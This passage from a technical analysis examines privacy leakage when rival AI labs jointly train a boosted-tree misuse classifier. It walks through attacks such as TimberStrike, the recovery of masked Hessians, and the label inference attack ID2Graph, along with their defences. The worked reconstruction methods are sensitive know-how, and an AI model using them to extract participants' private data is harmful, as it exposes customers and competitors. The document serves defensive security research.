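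Bagging can overcorrect because the labs correct the same error at the same time. If labs A, B and C each trained a first tree on speed, their leaf numbers for fast accounts would be 1.26, 1.04 and 0. The sum corresponds to a 91 percent probability of abuse, although only 80 percent of the fast accounts are abusive. NVFlare also offers bagging, and NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_opt.xgboost.tree_based.executor* (2022) shows that by default it divides the shrinkage factor by the number of participants. In this example, dividing by three would give 68 percent and leave later trees to correct the remaining error.

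*Gradient-less Federated Gradient Boosting Trees with Learnable Learning Rates* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) presents a variant called FedXGBllr. Each participant first trains a complete set of trees, and the server sends all the trees to every participant. The trees then stay fixed while the participants jointly train a small neural network that sets each tree's weight. According to the abstract, which Flower reprints beside its code, the method reduces communication by a factor of 25 to 700 and "boosts privacy" because it doesn't depend on sharing gradients.

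The other two systems exchange histograms. In NVFlare's histogram mode, every participant receives the summed histograms. In FedTree, the server picks the split itself and sends it out with the node's G and H.

| System | Each participant sends | Each participant receives |
|---|---|---|
| Flower, bagging | Its new tree in each round | Everyone's trees |
| Flower, cyclic | The whole model with its new tree, once per turn | The whole model, once per turn |
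| FedXGBllr | All its trees, then updates to the neural network | Everyone's trees, then the averaged network |
| NVFlare, histogram mode | A histogram for each node | The summed histogram |
| FedTree | A histogram for each node | The chosen split, with the summed G and H |

TimberStrike gives reason to doubt that exchanging trees is safer than exchanging histograms, because a tree trained by one participant describes that participant's data alone. *Secure Federated XGBoost with CUDA-accelerated Homomorphic Encryption via NVIDIA FLARE* (Xu, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) adds encryption to NVFlare and concentrates on protecting histograms. It calls exchanging trees "less likely to reveal sensitive information", because every participant will receive the trees anyway as part of the finished model.

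### What the first tree reveals

A saved XGBoost model contains each tree's tests and leaf values. According to XGBoost's *Introduction to Model IO*, it also contains `sum_hessian`, which holds H for every node, and `base_score`, which sets the model's starting prediction. TimberStrike starts with these two fields.

When a participant trains its first tree, every record still has the same probability p, so every record has the same Hessian, p(1 − p). A leaf with N records therefore has H = N × p(1 − p), and the attacker can calculate

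N = H / (p(1 − p))

The number of abusive accounts follows from G. Each innocent account contributes p to G, and each abusive one contributes p − 1. If a of the N accounts are abusive, the total is G = Np − a, so

a = Np − G

The file omits G but contains the leaf number v = −ηG/(H + λ), where η is the shrinkage factor. All participants know η and λ because they train with the same settings, so the attacker can solve for G.

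In the example with three labs, the leaf for fast accounts has H = 25. With the default shrinkage of 0.3, its leaf number is 0.3 × 30/26 ≈ 0.346, from which the attacker computes G = −(0.346/0.3) × 26 = −30. The attacker then finds that the leaf holds exactly N = 25/0.25 = 100 accounts, of which exactly 50 + 30 = 80 are abusive.

These are totals for all three labs, as in histogram training. Under bagging, lab A would receive lab B's own first tree, in which the leaf for fast accounts has H = 11.5 and G = −13. From these, lab A could work out that lab B has 46 fast accounts, 36 of them abusive.

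The trees aren't labelled by participant, and their order in the joint model can change from round to round. But each participant trains on the same records every time, so the H at the top of its trees changes only gradually. Di Gennaro and colleagues use this to identify which trees come from the same participant. In the example, the three participants' first trees would have H values of 137.5, 86.5 and 26 at the top. A lab with a rough idea of its competitors' sizes could probably guess which tree belonged to whom.

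### From counts to records

The attacker writes a table with one invented row for each account. In the example, 100 rows record "more than 30 requests per minute", with 80 of them marked as abusive, and 900 rows record "at most 30", with 20 marked as abusive. Real trees usually apply several tests in succession, and each test on the way to a leaf bounds a feature, so a tree of depth 8 can give each row up to eight bounds.

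Later trees add more bounds. Suppose the second tree separates accounts less than a week old from the rest. The attacker knows the probability the first tree gave each row, so it can calculate each row's g and h. With the unscaled leaf numbers from the example, an abusive fast account has g = −0.24 and h = 0.18, while an innocent slow one has g = 0.13 and h = 0.11. The attacker also knows G and H for the leaf of young accounts, and searches for a set of rows whose values add up to these sums. It then records "less than a week old" for every row in that set.

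Bounds from earlier trees limit the search. For instance, an account with more than 30 requests per minute can't reach a leaf that requires fewer than 10. With more trees, a row's bound might narrow from "more than 30" to "between 30 and 45". But the finished table may be wrong even if it is consistent with the trees, because several sets of rows may fit the same sums and the attacker can't tell apart rows with identical bounds and labels.

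Di Gennaro and colleagues gave an optimisation program up to ten minutes per tree to find the best assignment, running it on an ordinary laptop processor. At that limit, 100 trees take at most about 17 hours. The attacker follows the training protocol and does the extra work offline, so the other participants have nothing to notice. The paper points out that participants can be market competitors, for whom the others' training data is valuable.

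The attack is less precise against Flower's bagging and cyclic modes. Each participant builds its trees on top of the others' trees, and the attacker doesn't know exactly which leaves of those trees the victim's records fall into. The attacker instead uses a weighted average of the leaf values, which introduces errors.

### How much the attack reconstructed

In the main experiments, three participants jointly trained a model of 100 trees, and one of them ran the attack. The team tested tree depths from 3 to 8 on two public medical datasets. The Stroke dataset has 5,110 records with ten features each, most of them categories such as type of work. The Pima diabetes dataset has fewer than 800 records with eight numerical features. Only about 5 percent of the people in the Stroke data had had a stroke, so the team added artificial stroke cases until the two groups were the same size. Some of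 the records that the attack reconstructed were therefore of artificial patients.

Reconstruction accuracy is the share of entries in the rebuilt table that match the original, with the label counted as a feature. An algorithm first pairs each rebuilt row with an original row to make the overall match as good as possible. A category has to match exactly, while a number counts as correct if it is within 0.319 standard deviations of the true value. In the Pima data, that tolerance is 2.5 points for body mass index and almost four years for age. In the paper's illustration, a table of four rows scores 85 percent even though only two rows are completely right, because the other two are 80 percent and 60 percent right.

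The ranges below cover the six tree depths. The top five are the features that matter most to a model trained on the pooled data, including the label.

| System | Stroke, all features | Stroke, top five | Pima, all features | Pima, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedXGBllr | 84.3–87.5% | 88.9–95.6% | 65.9–68.2% | 79.2–82.6% |
| Flower, bagging | 76.0–82.6% | 83.8–91.1% | 56.6–64.8% | 72.3–78.0% |
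| Flower, cyclic | 73.1–83.3% | 83.6–89.6% | 54.5–62.7% | 71.7–79.7% |
| NVFlare | 82.1–86.9% | 86.6–94.1% | 64.4–67.9% | 83.0–84.5% |
| FedTree | 84.9–87.6% | 92.2–94.8% | 71.7–73.4% | 86.3–88.6% |

The paper's text gives a range of 73.05 to 86.86 percent for all Stroke features, but its detailed results go up to 87.63 percent. The highest score for the top five features is 95.63 percent, for FedXGBllr, which its designers had advertised as better for privacy. In FedXGBllr, each participant hands over all its trees in the first round, and no other participant's trees interfere with them. The scores for NVFlare and FedTree aren't directly comparable with the rest, because the attacker can rebuild only the combined table of all participants and can't tell which participant each record came from.

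Bagging and cyclic training resisted the attack best but produced worse models on the Pima data. Di Gennaro and colleagues measure model quality by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing would get 0.5. On Pima, NVFlare's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 for bagging and 0.67 to 0.76 for cyclic training.

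Most of the leakage came from the first tree, which alone was enough to reconstruct 70 to 79 percent of the Stroke entries. The later trees added an average of 7.19 percentage points on Stroke and 1.97 on Pima, but for bagging and cyclic training on Pima they made reconstruction slightly less accurate on average.

The paper doesn't provide a baseline, which makes the scores hard to interpret. On a feature with a bell-shaped distribution, entering the average in every row would be right about 25 percent of the time. Categories can be much easier to guess. For example, writing "no heart disease" in every row of the Stroke table would mostly be correct. The pairing of rows raises the score further. The attack clearly recovered real information, since the counts and labels per leaf are exact, but 85 percent overstates how much it improved on a well-informed guess.

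Dataset size matters too. After the attack appeared, NVIDIA's *Federated Learning for XGBoost* reported that, in the company's own tests, the attack scored 65.80 percent on the diabetes data but only 8.72 percent on a set of 284,807 credit card transactions. NVIDIA concludes that the risk may be small for such data. It adds that synthetic records from its privacy tool, which have no one-to-one link to real people, scored 51.98 percent in the same comparison.

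NVIDIA sells the hardware that much of this software runs on, and its test is weaker than it looks. The attack's score of 8.72 percent is below what an attacker would be expected to get on bell-shaped data by filling in averages, so a better attacker could probably improve on it. Still, it is plausible that the attack recovers less detail from larger datasets, because a few hundred leaves can't describe hundreds of thousands of records closely. A lab's account table would be at least as large as the credit card data, so individual customers at a big lab are probably safer from this attack than the patients in the Stroke data.

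A larger dataset does much less to protect the counts. The formula for N works as well for a million accounts as for a hundred, and the attacker gets the counts before reconstructing any rows.

### Why secure aggregation does not stop a participant

TimberStrike needs only the sum of the participants' histograms, so it works just as well against FedTree's secure aggregation and NVFlare's encryption. These defenses protect participants from a curious server, but in this attack the curious party is another participant.

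In NVFlare's encrypted mode, as Xu and colleagues describe it, each participant encrypts its histograms, the server adds them without being able to read them, and every participant decrypts the total. This takes little computation. With five participants, 30 features and 256 bins per feature, each round requires ten encryptions and eight additions of encrypted lists. But the protection ends at decryption, when every participant can read the summed histograms.

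Suppose labs A, B and C train this way. Lab A decrypts the sums for fast accounts, G = −30 and H = 25, and calculates that the three labs have 100 fast accounts, 80 of them abusive. It subtracts its own 50 accounts, 42 of them abusive, and learns that labs B and C together have 50, of which 38 are abusive. If lab A also knows that lab C is small, these totals give it a good estimate of lab B's true figures, which are 46 accounts and 36 abusive ones. If only labs A and B took part, the remainder would be lab B's exact figures, so NVIDIA's *NVFlare XGBoost User Guide* requires at least three participants in this mode.

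Adding participants makes it harder to tell which participant holds which accounts, but the accounts remain exposed. Di Gennaro and colleagues repeated the attack on FedTree with the same Stroke data split among 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 participants. The attack's accuracy dropped slightly between three and five participants, then stayed about the same. A sum over 30 parts contains nearly the same information as a sum over three parts of the same data.

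The summed histograms also contain information that TimberStrike doesn't use. At the start of training, the formula for N gives the number of accounts in every bin of every feature, including features the model never splits on. After subtracting its own accounts, lab A would know how labs B and C's customers are distributed by usage, age and every other feature in the table, which is close to what market research on its competitors would provide.

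The labs would also have to choose carefully who runs the server. Every participant in NVFlare's encrypted mode can decrypt, so a lab that also ran the server could read each rival's histogram separately. An independent host, such as the Frontier Model Forum, would avoid this as long as it didn't collude with any of the labs.

### What noise achieved

Differential privacy is the one standard defence that applies to a curious participant, since noise added to a histogram remains in the sum the participant receives. Di Gennaro and colleagues tested it on FedTree, the only one of the five systems to offer it, but they had to complete FedTree's code for horizontal data. They used only the Pima data because models trained on the Stroke data were already poor without noise.

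| ε per histogram | Total ε | Model's AUC | Reconstruction from the first tree | Reconstruction from all trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 0.810 | 65.5% | 72.8% |
| 1 | 200 | 0.781 | 60.7% | 70.5% |
| 0.25 | 50 | 0.650 | 60.0% | 61.6% |
| 0.125 | 25 | 0.605 | 60.3% | 54.4% |

In this test, the noise reduced the model's quality more than it reduced the attack's success. At the strictest setting, the model was not much better than a coin toss, yet the attacker still got more than half of the entries right. The attacker could have got 60 percent right by ignoring the later trees, which were so noisy that using them made the reconstruction less accurate.

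That doesn't mean differential privacy fails against reconstruction. The ε was only 0.125 per histogram, but a participant sees the histogram sums for 100 trees, and by FedTree's accounting the total is 25. At ε = 25, a result can be up to e^25, or about 72 billion, times as likely with a given record as without it, which is almost no guarantee. The test had no setting with a total ε near 1, where the guarantee would be meaningful. With so few records and noise in every histogram, the model would probably have been useless at that level. Larger datasets can tolerate more noise, and a later section covers more efficient ways to add it.

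### Leaving numbers out of the messages

TimberStrike relies heavily on H, so one defense is to stop sending it. NVIDIA now does this in NVFlare's bagging and cyclic modes by overwriting every sum_hessian value with 1 before a participant sends a tree. NVIDIA expects this to weaken the attack substantially, but its published figures come from tests without the masking.

The masking has a gap that simple algebra can exploit. According to NVIDIA's source code, the software changes no other field in the tree, and XGBoost's format also stores a weight for every node and the gain of every split. Write w for the weight of a node before shrinkage, and w_L and w_R for the weights of its two children. At every node, −G = w(H + λ), and the parent's G is the sum of its children's. With γ = 0, this gives two equations:

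w(H_L + H_R + λ) = w_L(H_L + λ) + w_R(H_R + λ)

2 × gain = w_L²(H_L + λ) + w_R²(H_R + λ) − w²(H_L + H_R + λ)

Only H_L and H_R are unknown. In the example, the weights are −400/251 for the top node, −430/226 for slow accounts and 30/26 for fast ones, and the gain is about 107.7. The only solution is H_L = 225 and H_R = 25, the values masking was supposed to hide. Nobody appears to have tried this calculation on masked trees from a real system. NVFlare could prevent this recovery by overwriting the weights and gains too, since predictions need only the tests and the leaf numbers.

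NVIDIA also suggests requiring a minimum H for every leaf, such as 100. At p = 0.5, that means at least 400 accounts per leaf. Larger leaves reveal less about individuals, but this rule would forbid the split on speed in the example because there are only 100 fast accounts. A misuse classifier often has to recognise groups this small.

Di Gennaro and colleagues propose a more thorough fix for histogram training. The server would add up the histograms, choose the split and broadcast only the split, or only the leaf number once a branch is complete. Participants would never see G or H. They argue that this removes the information the attack exploits, but leave testing to future work. SecretFlow, a free toolkit for computing on private data, already has a similar system. Its documentation, *Horizontally Federated XGBoost*, describes a server that adds histograms by secure aggregation, selects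 the split and sends it back. The server still sees the sums, so the labs would have to trust whoever runs it. NVIDIA lists the same idea as a possible future improvement, but notes that it is hard to combine with homomorphic encryption, because the server would have to calculate and compare gains without being able to read the histograms.

The example can serve as a small test of the repair. Suppose lab A receives only the split at 30 requests per minute and the leaf number for fast accounts, which is exactly 30/26 before shrinkage. Lab A knows that p = 0.5 and λ = 1, so for a leaf with N accounts, a of them abusive, it can write

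(a − N/2) / (N/4 + 1) = 30/26

N and a must both be whole numbers, so N + 4 must be a multiple of 52. The leaf therefore contains 48, 100, 152 or 204 accounts, and so on in steps of 52. Lab A can rule out 48 because it has 50 fast accounts itself. It can't tell which of the remaining numbers is correct, but the share of abusive accounts is close to 80 percent for all of them, so Lab A knows that share almost exactly.

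If a second tree also splits on speed, Lab A can tell which candidate is correct by calculating the leaf number each would produce in that tree.

| Accounts in the leaf | Abusive accounts | Share abusive | Leaf number in the second tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 39 | 81.3% | 0.257 |
| 100 | 80 | 80.0% | 0.207 |
| 152 | 121 | 79.6% | 0.190 |
| 204 | 162 | 79.4% | 0.181 |

When the server broadcasts 0.207, Lab A infers that the leaf contains 100 accounts, 80 of them abusive, without seeing G or H. It can then subtract its own accounts as before.

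The repair would protect realistic models better. Leaves in different deep trees rarely contain exactly the same accounts, so lab A would have to combine numbers from many leaves with different members. For leaves with millions of accounts, rounding in the stored numbers would also make the result less precise. How much an attacker could recover under those conditions is unknown. But a lab needs the leaf numbers to use its copy of the classifier, and those numbers depend on the same sums that the repair withholds.

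## SecureBoost: encrypted gradients and what still leaks

Adding up histograms doesn't work for vertical data, where the labs hold different facts about the same people. *SecureBoost* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2019) presented the best-known method for this case. Lab A encrypts its gradients and sends them to the other labs, which add them up without being able to read them. The Chinese bank WeBank developed SecureBoost with university researchers and released it in FATE, a free platform for federated learning. Researchers have tested and attacked it on credit records and other public datasets, so we can only infer how it would behave on labs' account tables.

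### Finding a split without seeing the labels

Suppose 1,000 people use the services of labs A, B and C, and lab A's reviewers have found 100 of them abusive. Lab B's table records how many other networks each person's code scans per day. SecureBoost finds a split in six steps.

1. The labs run a matching protocol, which a later section explains, to find the people they have in common.
2. Lab A calculates g and h for each person, encrypts them with its own key and sends them to labs B and C, together with the instance space of the current node.
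3. Lab B divides each of its features into bins at chosen percentiles and adds up the encrypted g and h in each bin. It sends the encrypted sums back, and lab C does the same.
4. Lab A decrypts all the sums and calculates the gain of every possible split, including splits on its own features.
5. If the best split is on lab B's feature, lab A tells lab B the numbers of the feature and the bin. Lab B looks up the threshold, saves it in a private table under a record number, and returns that number with a list of the people on the left side.
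6. Lab A divides the node in two and sends out the new instance spaces for the next round.

Suppose 100 people scan more than five networks a day and 80 of them are abusive. Lab A then decrypts G = −30 and H = 25 for this group, and the gain is about 107.7, as in the earlier example. Encrypted addition is exact, so the labs get the same splits as if they had pooled their tables.

The finished model is split between the labs. Lab A knows the shape of each tree, the number at each leaf and who owns each node, but only a node's owner knows its threshold. To score a new person, lab A starts at the top of each tree and asks the owner of each node it reaches which way the person goes. No lab can use the classifier alone, and lab B learns from each question it receives that lab A is checking that person.

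SecureBoost uses Paillier encryption, in which multiplying two encrypted numbers produces an encryption of their sum. In a toy version, lab A picks two secret primes, 5 and 7, and publishes their product, n = 35. To encrypt a number m, it picks a random r and calculates

c = (1 + mn) × rⁿ mod n²

where "mod n²" means the remainder after division by n², here 1,225. With r = 2, the number 3 becomes 683. With r = 3, the number 4 becomes 1,062. Lab B multiplies 683 by 1,062 and gets a remainder of 146. To decrypt this, lab A raises 146 to the power 12, the lowest common multiple of 5 − 1 and 7 − 1, which leaves a remainder of 491. It subtracts 1, divides by 35 and gets 14. Finally it multiplies by 3, because 12 × 3 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 35. The result is 42, which leaves a remainder of 7, the sum of 3 and 4.

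The encryption needs the random r because every gradient in the first tree is 0.5 or −0.5. Without r, all the abusive people would have the same ciphertext, and lab B could sort people by label without decrypting anything.

Paillier encryption depends on n being hard to factor. The public factoring record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it rose to 896 bits, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Cheng and colleagues used 512-bit keys in their experiments, while Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos (2020), in *Mitigating Leakage in Federated Learning with Trusted Hardware*, used 2048-bit keys. If labs copied the 512-bit setting, their keys would be well below the record, and anyone who factored lab A's key could read every label.

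### What the label holder learns

Lab A needs to know only which split is best, but SecureBoost lets it decrypt the sums for every bin of every feature that labs B and C hold. Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos showed that these sums can reveal the order of the other labs' feature values.

In their example, the passive party has one feature with the values 20, 30 and 15 for records 1, 2 and 3. The active party's gradients for these records are −1, 0.6 and 0.2. A split between 15 and 20 produces the sums 0.2 on the low side and −0.4 on the high side. No other record or combination of records sums to 0.2, so the active party knows that record 3 has the lowest value. A split between 20 and 30 produces −0.8 and 0.6. Only record 2 matches 0.6, so it has the highest value. The active party now knows the full order from lowest to highest, 3, 1, 2, without having seen the values.

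This works because every combination of the three gradients has a different sum. With 1,000 people and only two gradient values in the first tree, many combinations have the same sum, so lab A learns only how many abusive and innocent people are in each bin. Gradients vary more in later trees, but people with the same label who have shared a leaf in every earlier tree still have identical gradients.

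Lab A also gets more direct information from the list it receives in step 5. If the model splits on lab B's feature at the top of three trees, with three different thresholds, lab A can sort all 1,000 people into four ranked groups. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that lab A sees these lists and consider this unavoidable unless the labs accept much slower predictions.

An attacker who knows the order of the values and roughly how they are distributed can estimate each value. Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos tested this on 150,000 financial records, with ages from 21 to 109 and salaries up to $3 million. Their attacker sorted the records by the inferred order and then assigned values from an approximate distribution in steps of 10 percent. The attacker guessed 78 percent of ages within two years and 81 percent of salaries within $1,000. More than 99 percent of guesses were within five years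 for age and $2,000 for salary. An attacker who knew only the minimum and maximum did better than random guessing but couldn't guess individual values accurately.

The paper suggests census data as a source for the distribution. No census records how many networks a user's code scans, but rival labs sell similar products, so if lab A has its own coding assistant, figures from its customers would probably be a good approximation.

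Lab B's choice of bins could also reveal a feature's distribution. *An Efficient Learning Framework For Federated XGBoost Using Secret Sharing* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2021) points out that lab A can count the people in a bin whenever they all have the same h. If the bins have equal widths, these counts show the shape of the distribution. SecureBoost uses percentile bins, which mostly avoid this because each contains about the same number of people.

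Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos stopped the sums from leaking information by choosing the split inside a trusted execution environment. In one version, every party has this trusted hardware. Each passive party's hardware receives the gradients, finds that party's best split and sends only that split's score to the active party's hardware. In the other version, only the active party needs trusted hardware. The active party masks each gradient by adding a random number, and the passive parties sum the masked gradients and encrypt the sums so that only the active party's hardware can decrypt them. That hardware then subtracts the random numbers and outputs the best split.

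Both versions were faster than SecureBoost because they replaced Paillier with encryption that needs much less computation. Training on 100,000 records took 314 seconds with hardware at every party and 323 seconds with hardware at the active party alone, against 1,697 seconds for SecureBoost. These times exclude transmission, but the amount of data sent also fell, from 307 megabytes to 9 and 33 megabytes respectively.

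The repair changes only how the parties find a split. Lab A still receives the list of people on each side of the winning threshold, so it can still rank them in coarse groups. The paper concludes that passive parties learn nothing, but labs B and C still receive the instance spaces, and later attacks used these to infer labels. The paper also mentions attacks on Intel's version of the hardware.

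### What the feature holders learn

A good tree puts people with the same label in the same leaf. In the example, lab B knows which 100 people scan more than five networks and that lab A chose this threshold. If lab B guesses that these 100 are abusive and the other 900 are innocent, it is right about 960 people and finds 80 of the 100 who are actually abusive. Lab B could have suspected the scanners anyway, but lab A's choice confirms that the suspicion is worth acting on.

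Cheng and colleagues recognised part of this problem, showing that the first tree's leaf numbers reveal the share of positive labels in each leaf, much as in horizontal training. They propose keeping the leaf numbers at lab A and having it train the first tree alone, on only its own features. Labs B and C join from the second tree, when the gradients depend less directly on the labels.

This variant, Reduced-Leakage SecureBoost, had little effect on accuracy. AUC fell from 0.846 to 0.842 on a dataset of 150,000 credit records and from 0.770 to 0.768 on one of 30,000. The evidence that it protects labels is weaker. Cheng and colleagues measured purity, the share of a leaf's records that have its most common label, and reported that the average in the smaller dataset fell from 0.72 in the first tree to 0.64 in the second. But about 78 percent of the people in that dataset paid on time, so the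 average purity can't be lower than 0.78, however a tree divides them. The reported figures must therefore describe a different selection of records or a different measure.

*Eliminating Label Leakage in Tree-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (Takahashi, Liu and Liu, 2023) tested the leak with an attack called ID2Graph, in which a passive party follows the protocol and saves the instance spaces it sees.

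The attack first builds a graph with one point for each person and connects two people whenever they share a leaf. Each shared leaf adds 1 to the connection's weight in the first tree, 0.6 in the second, and 0.36 in the third, because later trees contain less information about the labels. The attacker can use only the leaves it has access to, mainly those below splits on its own features.

Next, the program looks for communities, groups of people with many connections among themselves and few to others. It starts with each person in a separate group and moves people between groups as long as this increases the weight of the connections inside groups, compared with what random connections would produce. It then treats each group as a single point and repeats the process.

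Finally, the attacker adds each person's community to its own feature table and uses a standard clustering program to group people with similar rows into as many clusters as there are possible labels. The clusters are unlabeled, but in misuse data the smaller one is the obvious guess for the abusive people.

Takahashi and colleagues tested this on nine datasets, giving the attacker half the features and training five trees of depth 6. They scored the clusters by V-measure, which is 1 for a perfect match with the labels and 0 for no relationship. The table has their results for XGBoost on five of the datasets.

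| Dataset | Records | Classes | Attacker's features alone | ID2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 2 | 0.554 | 0.736 |
| Parkinson | 756 | 2 | 0.091 | 0.224 |
| Phishing | 11,055 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.342 |
| Drive | 58,509 | 11 | 0.283 | 0.660 |
| Pucrio | 165,632 | 5 | 0.075 | 0.470 |

The phishing data is closest to misuse detection. For two classes of equal size with equally frequent errors, a V-measure of 0.342 would mean that about 83 percent of the records are in the right cluster, and 0.001 would mean about 52 percent. The attacker's own features were almost useless for guessing the labels, so nearly all of its success came from the training messages. But the results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.183. ID2Graph generally did better with deeper trees, until the leaves held too few records to show a pattern.

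WeBank's own researchers found a similar attack, which they call the Instance Clustering Attack (Ren, Kang and colleagues, 2023, *SecureBoost Hyperparameter Tuning via Multi-Objective Federated Learning*). The attacker measures how similar two people are by the share of trees in which they land in the same leaf, so two people who share a leaf in 15 of 20 trees have a similarity of 0.75. A clustering program then groups people by similarity, and the attacker needs to know one person's label in each cluster to label the whole cluster. Lab B could probably get these labels from people it had caught itself.

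*Hyperparameter Optimization for SecureBoost via Constrained Multi-Objective Federated Learning* (Kang, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, reports that the attack revealed up to 84 percent of the labels. That result comes from 2,000 artificial records with two classes. The team scored the attack on equal numbers of records from each class, so random guessing would get 50 percent right. Abusive accounts are usually a small minority, so the test doesn't show how well the attack would pick them out.

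An attacker may not need any known labels. *LEA* (2026) describes an attack on vertical training that clusters the records, tries every way of assigning labels to the clusters, and trains a simulated model for each. The attack compares gradients to find the assignment whose model behaves most like the real one, so it would need adapting to SecureBoost, which encrypts them. But with only two labels, there are just two assignments to try.

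### Keeping the labels from the feature holders

The simplest defence extends Cheng and colleagues' idea from one local tree to several. Kang and colleagues found that the leaves reveal most about the labels in the first few trees, so they had the active party train these alone. Ten local trees reduced the leakage by 25.1 percent and the model's quality by 1.6 percent. An attack that started at 84 percent would still get about 59 percent of the labels right if the reduction is in percentage points, or 63 percent if it is relative. The defence also depends on lab A's features being good enough to make a useful start. If the abuse shows up mainly in lab B's data, local trees will leave most of the errors for the joint trees to correct, and those errors will still correlate closely with the labels.

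Ren and colleagues also tried a purity threshold. When the share of people in a node with the same label reaches the threshold, the active party excludes the other parties and builds the rest of that branch itself. This works when the classes are similar in size, but not when abuse is rare. In the example, 90 percent of the people are innocent before any split, so a threshold of 90 percent would exclude labs B and C from the start. With a threshold of 95 percent they could take part, but the group with 80 abusive people out of 100 would count as safe to share with them because its purity is only 80 percent, even though it reveals far more about who is abusive than the first node does.

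Takahashi and colleagues' defence, ID-LMID, avoids this mistake by comparing each node with the whole population. It limits mutual information, a measure of how much knowing whether someone is in a node tells you about that person's label. If q is the share of abusive people in a group and Q is their share overall, lab A calculates

D = q ln(q/Q) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − Q))

once for the people in the node and once for everyone else. The larger result is an upper bound on the mutual information, and it must stay below a chosen limit. In the example, Q is 0.1. For the 100 scanners, q is 0.8 and D is about 1.36. For the other 900 people, D is about 0.05. A limit of 2 would allow the split, but a limit of 1 would not. Lab A would have to reject lab B's candidate and choose another split.

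In most of Takahashi and colleagues' tests, this defence gave a better compromise between model quality and label leakage than the others. For a misuse classifier, though, a strict limit forbids the most useful splits, which are those that isolate a rare group of abusers. The limit also applies to each node separately, so two nodes that each stay within it can together reveal more than it allows. ID2Graph works by combining nodes from many trees.

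ID-LMID could also make the ordering attack easier, because it gives lab A another set of sums about the other labs' features, on top of the gradient and Hessian sums. To check the limit, lab A encrypts the labels, labs B and C add them up for every candidate split, and lab A decrypts the results.

Lab A could instead add noise to the labels before training. With two labels and ε = 1, it would keep each label with about 73 percent probability and flip it otherwise. This gives each label differential privacy, whatever labs B and C do with the instance spaces. But when abuse is rare, most of the "abusive" labels will be false. In the example, about 73 of the 100 abusive people would keep their label, and about 242 of the 900 innocent people would be labeled abusive.

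Takahashi and colleagues reduce the damage with Grafting-LDP. After the joint training, the active party checks each tree from the leaves upward. Where the noise has changed a leaf's majority label, the active party regrows that part of the tree from its own features and the true labels. The other parties never see the regrown branches, so their view still depends only on noisy labels. Grafting works only for random forests, whose trees are trained independently. In boosting, changing one tree would change the errors that the next tree has to correct.

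*Bilateral Differentially Private Vertical Federated Boosted Decision Trees* (2025) adds the noise to the gradients instead. The passive parties generate the noise, and the active party adds it to g and h before sending them. This method also assumes that everyone follows the protocol.

Xie and colleagues' system, MP-FedXGB, hides the instance spaces themselves. It represents each node by a list with a 1 for every person in the node and a 0 for everyone else, which the parties hold only as secret shares. When lab B splits a node, it doesn't know who is in the node, so it makes a list for all 1,000 people, with a 1 for everyone who falls on a given side of the split. The parties then secretly multiply the two lists entry by entry, and the products mark the people who belong in the new node.

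If lab B's features determine every split from the top of a tree to a leaf, lab B can still work out who is in that leaf from its own table. Xie and colleagues prevent this by requiring the active party to make the first split in each tree. They tested this under difficult conditions, with the active party holding only 10 percent of the features. In trees of depth 3, AUC fell from 0.841 to 0.826 on credit data and by less than 0.001 on income data. In deeper trees, the difference was never more than 0.004.

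MP-FedXGB also keeps lab A from reading the sums for each bin, which addresses the ordering attack. But to compare two splits, the active party and one other party each reconstruct an intermediate number, and the design relies on them not exchanging these numbers. A later section covers protocols that hide all intermediate values.

### Which repairs the software includes

FATE includes the simplest of these defences. *Hetero SecureBoost*, part of FATE's version 2 documentation, lists support for a "complete secure tree". Kang and colleagues explain that with this setting the active party trains one tree alone before joint training begins. They also say that FATE 1.11.2 included their defence, which uses several local trees. According to FATE's release notes, an earlier release, 1.7.2, improved the protection of predictions, but that doesn't affect what the parties learn during training.

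The hardware repair has also run on FATE, where Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos tested both versions. FATE's list of SecureBoost features doesn't mention trusted hardware, masked instance spaces, label noise or mutual-information limits. The list may be incomplete, so labs would have to check the current code before relying on any of these or ruling them out.

A single local tree is probably not enough protection. When Ren and colleagues tested FATE's default settings with this protection switched on, they still found relatively high leakage under the Instance Clustering Attack.

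Other packages have similar limits. SecretFlow can also train the first tree on the label holder's data alone, but its documentation warns that SecureBoost "is not a provably secure algorithm" and that known attacks could expose data. NVFlare's *XGBoost User Guide* lists encrypting the gradients as the main security goal of its vertical mode. A second goal, described as useful but less important, is to let each participant see only the split values for its own features. For rival labs, that goal may matter almost as much, because the split values would be so useful to abusers.

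## Training that reveals only the agreed output

SecureBoost leaks information because the labs see intermediate results, such as the sums for each bin and which people reach each node. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) can keep the gradients, counts, splits and paths in secret shares throughout training, so that nobody sees anything except the agreed output.

Yehuda Lindell and Benny Pinkas designed the first protocol for training a decision tree this way, according to *Squirrel* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2023). In *Privacy Preserving Data Mining* (2000), two parties hold different records with the same features and train one tree. Both papers use the same definition of privacy. A protocol is private if someone who has only one party's input and output could forge the messages that party receives during training, and no practical test could tell the forgeries from the real messages. The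 real messages then contain nothing the party couldn't have worked out from its own input and output.

This definition protects everything except the output, so the labs would first have to decide what the output is. In Lindell and Pinkas's protocol, both parties receive the finished tree, so they can announce each test as soon as they have chosen it, and each party sorts its own records. Labs A, B and C could train boosted trees in the same way. Each lab would add up a histogram for its own accounts and divide it into shares. The labs would calculate the gains and choose the best split in secret, then announce only the split and, at the end of each branch, the leaf number.

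This would be the repair Di Gennaro and colleagues proposed against TimberStrike, but without a server that sees the sums. The secret calculation would handle only histograms, so its workload wouldn't depend on the number of accounts. The labs could still work out some of the counts from the leaf numbers, as lab A did in the earlier example. Labs that want to hide the tree from one another, or that hold different features of the same people, need a protocol that hides more.

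### Training one hidden tree

*Ents*, by Lin, Han and colleagues (2024), trains a tree that none of its three parties can read. It uses a form of secret sharing that splits every number into three pieces and gives each party two of them. If the pieces of 42 are 71, 15 and 56, the first party holds 71 and 15, the second holds 15 and 56, and the third holds 56 and 71. One party alone learns nothing, but any two together hold all three pieces.

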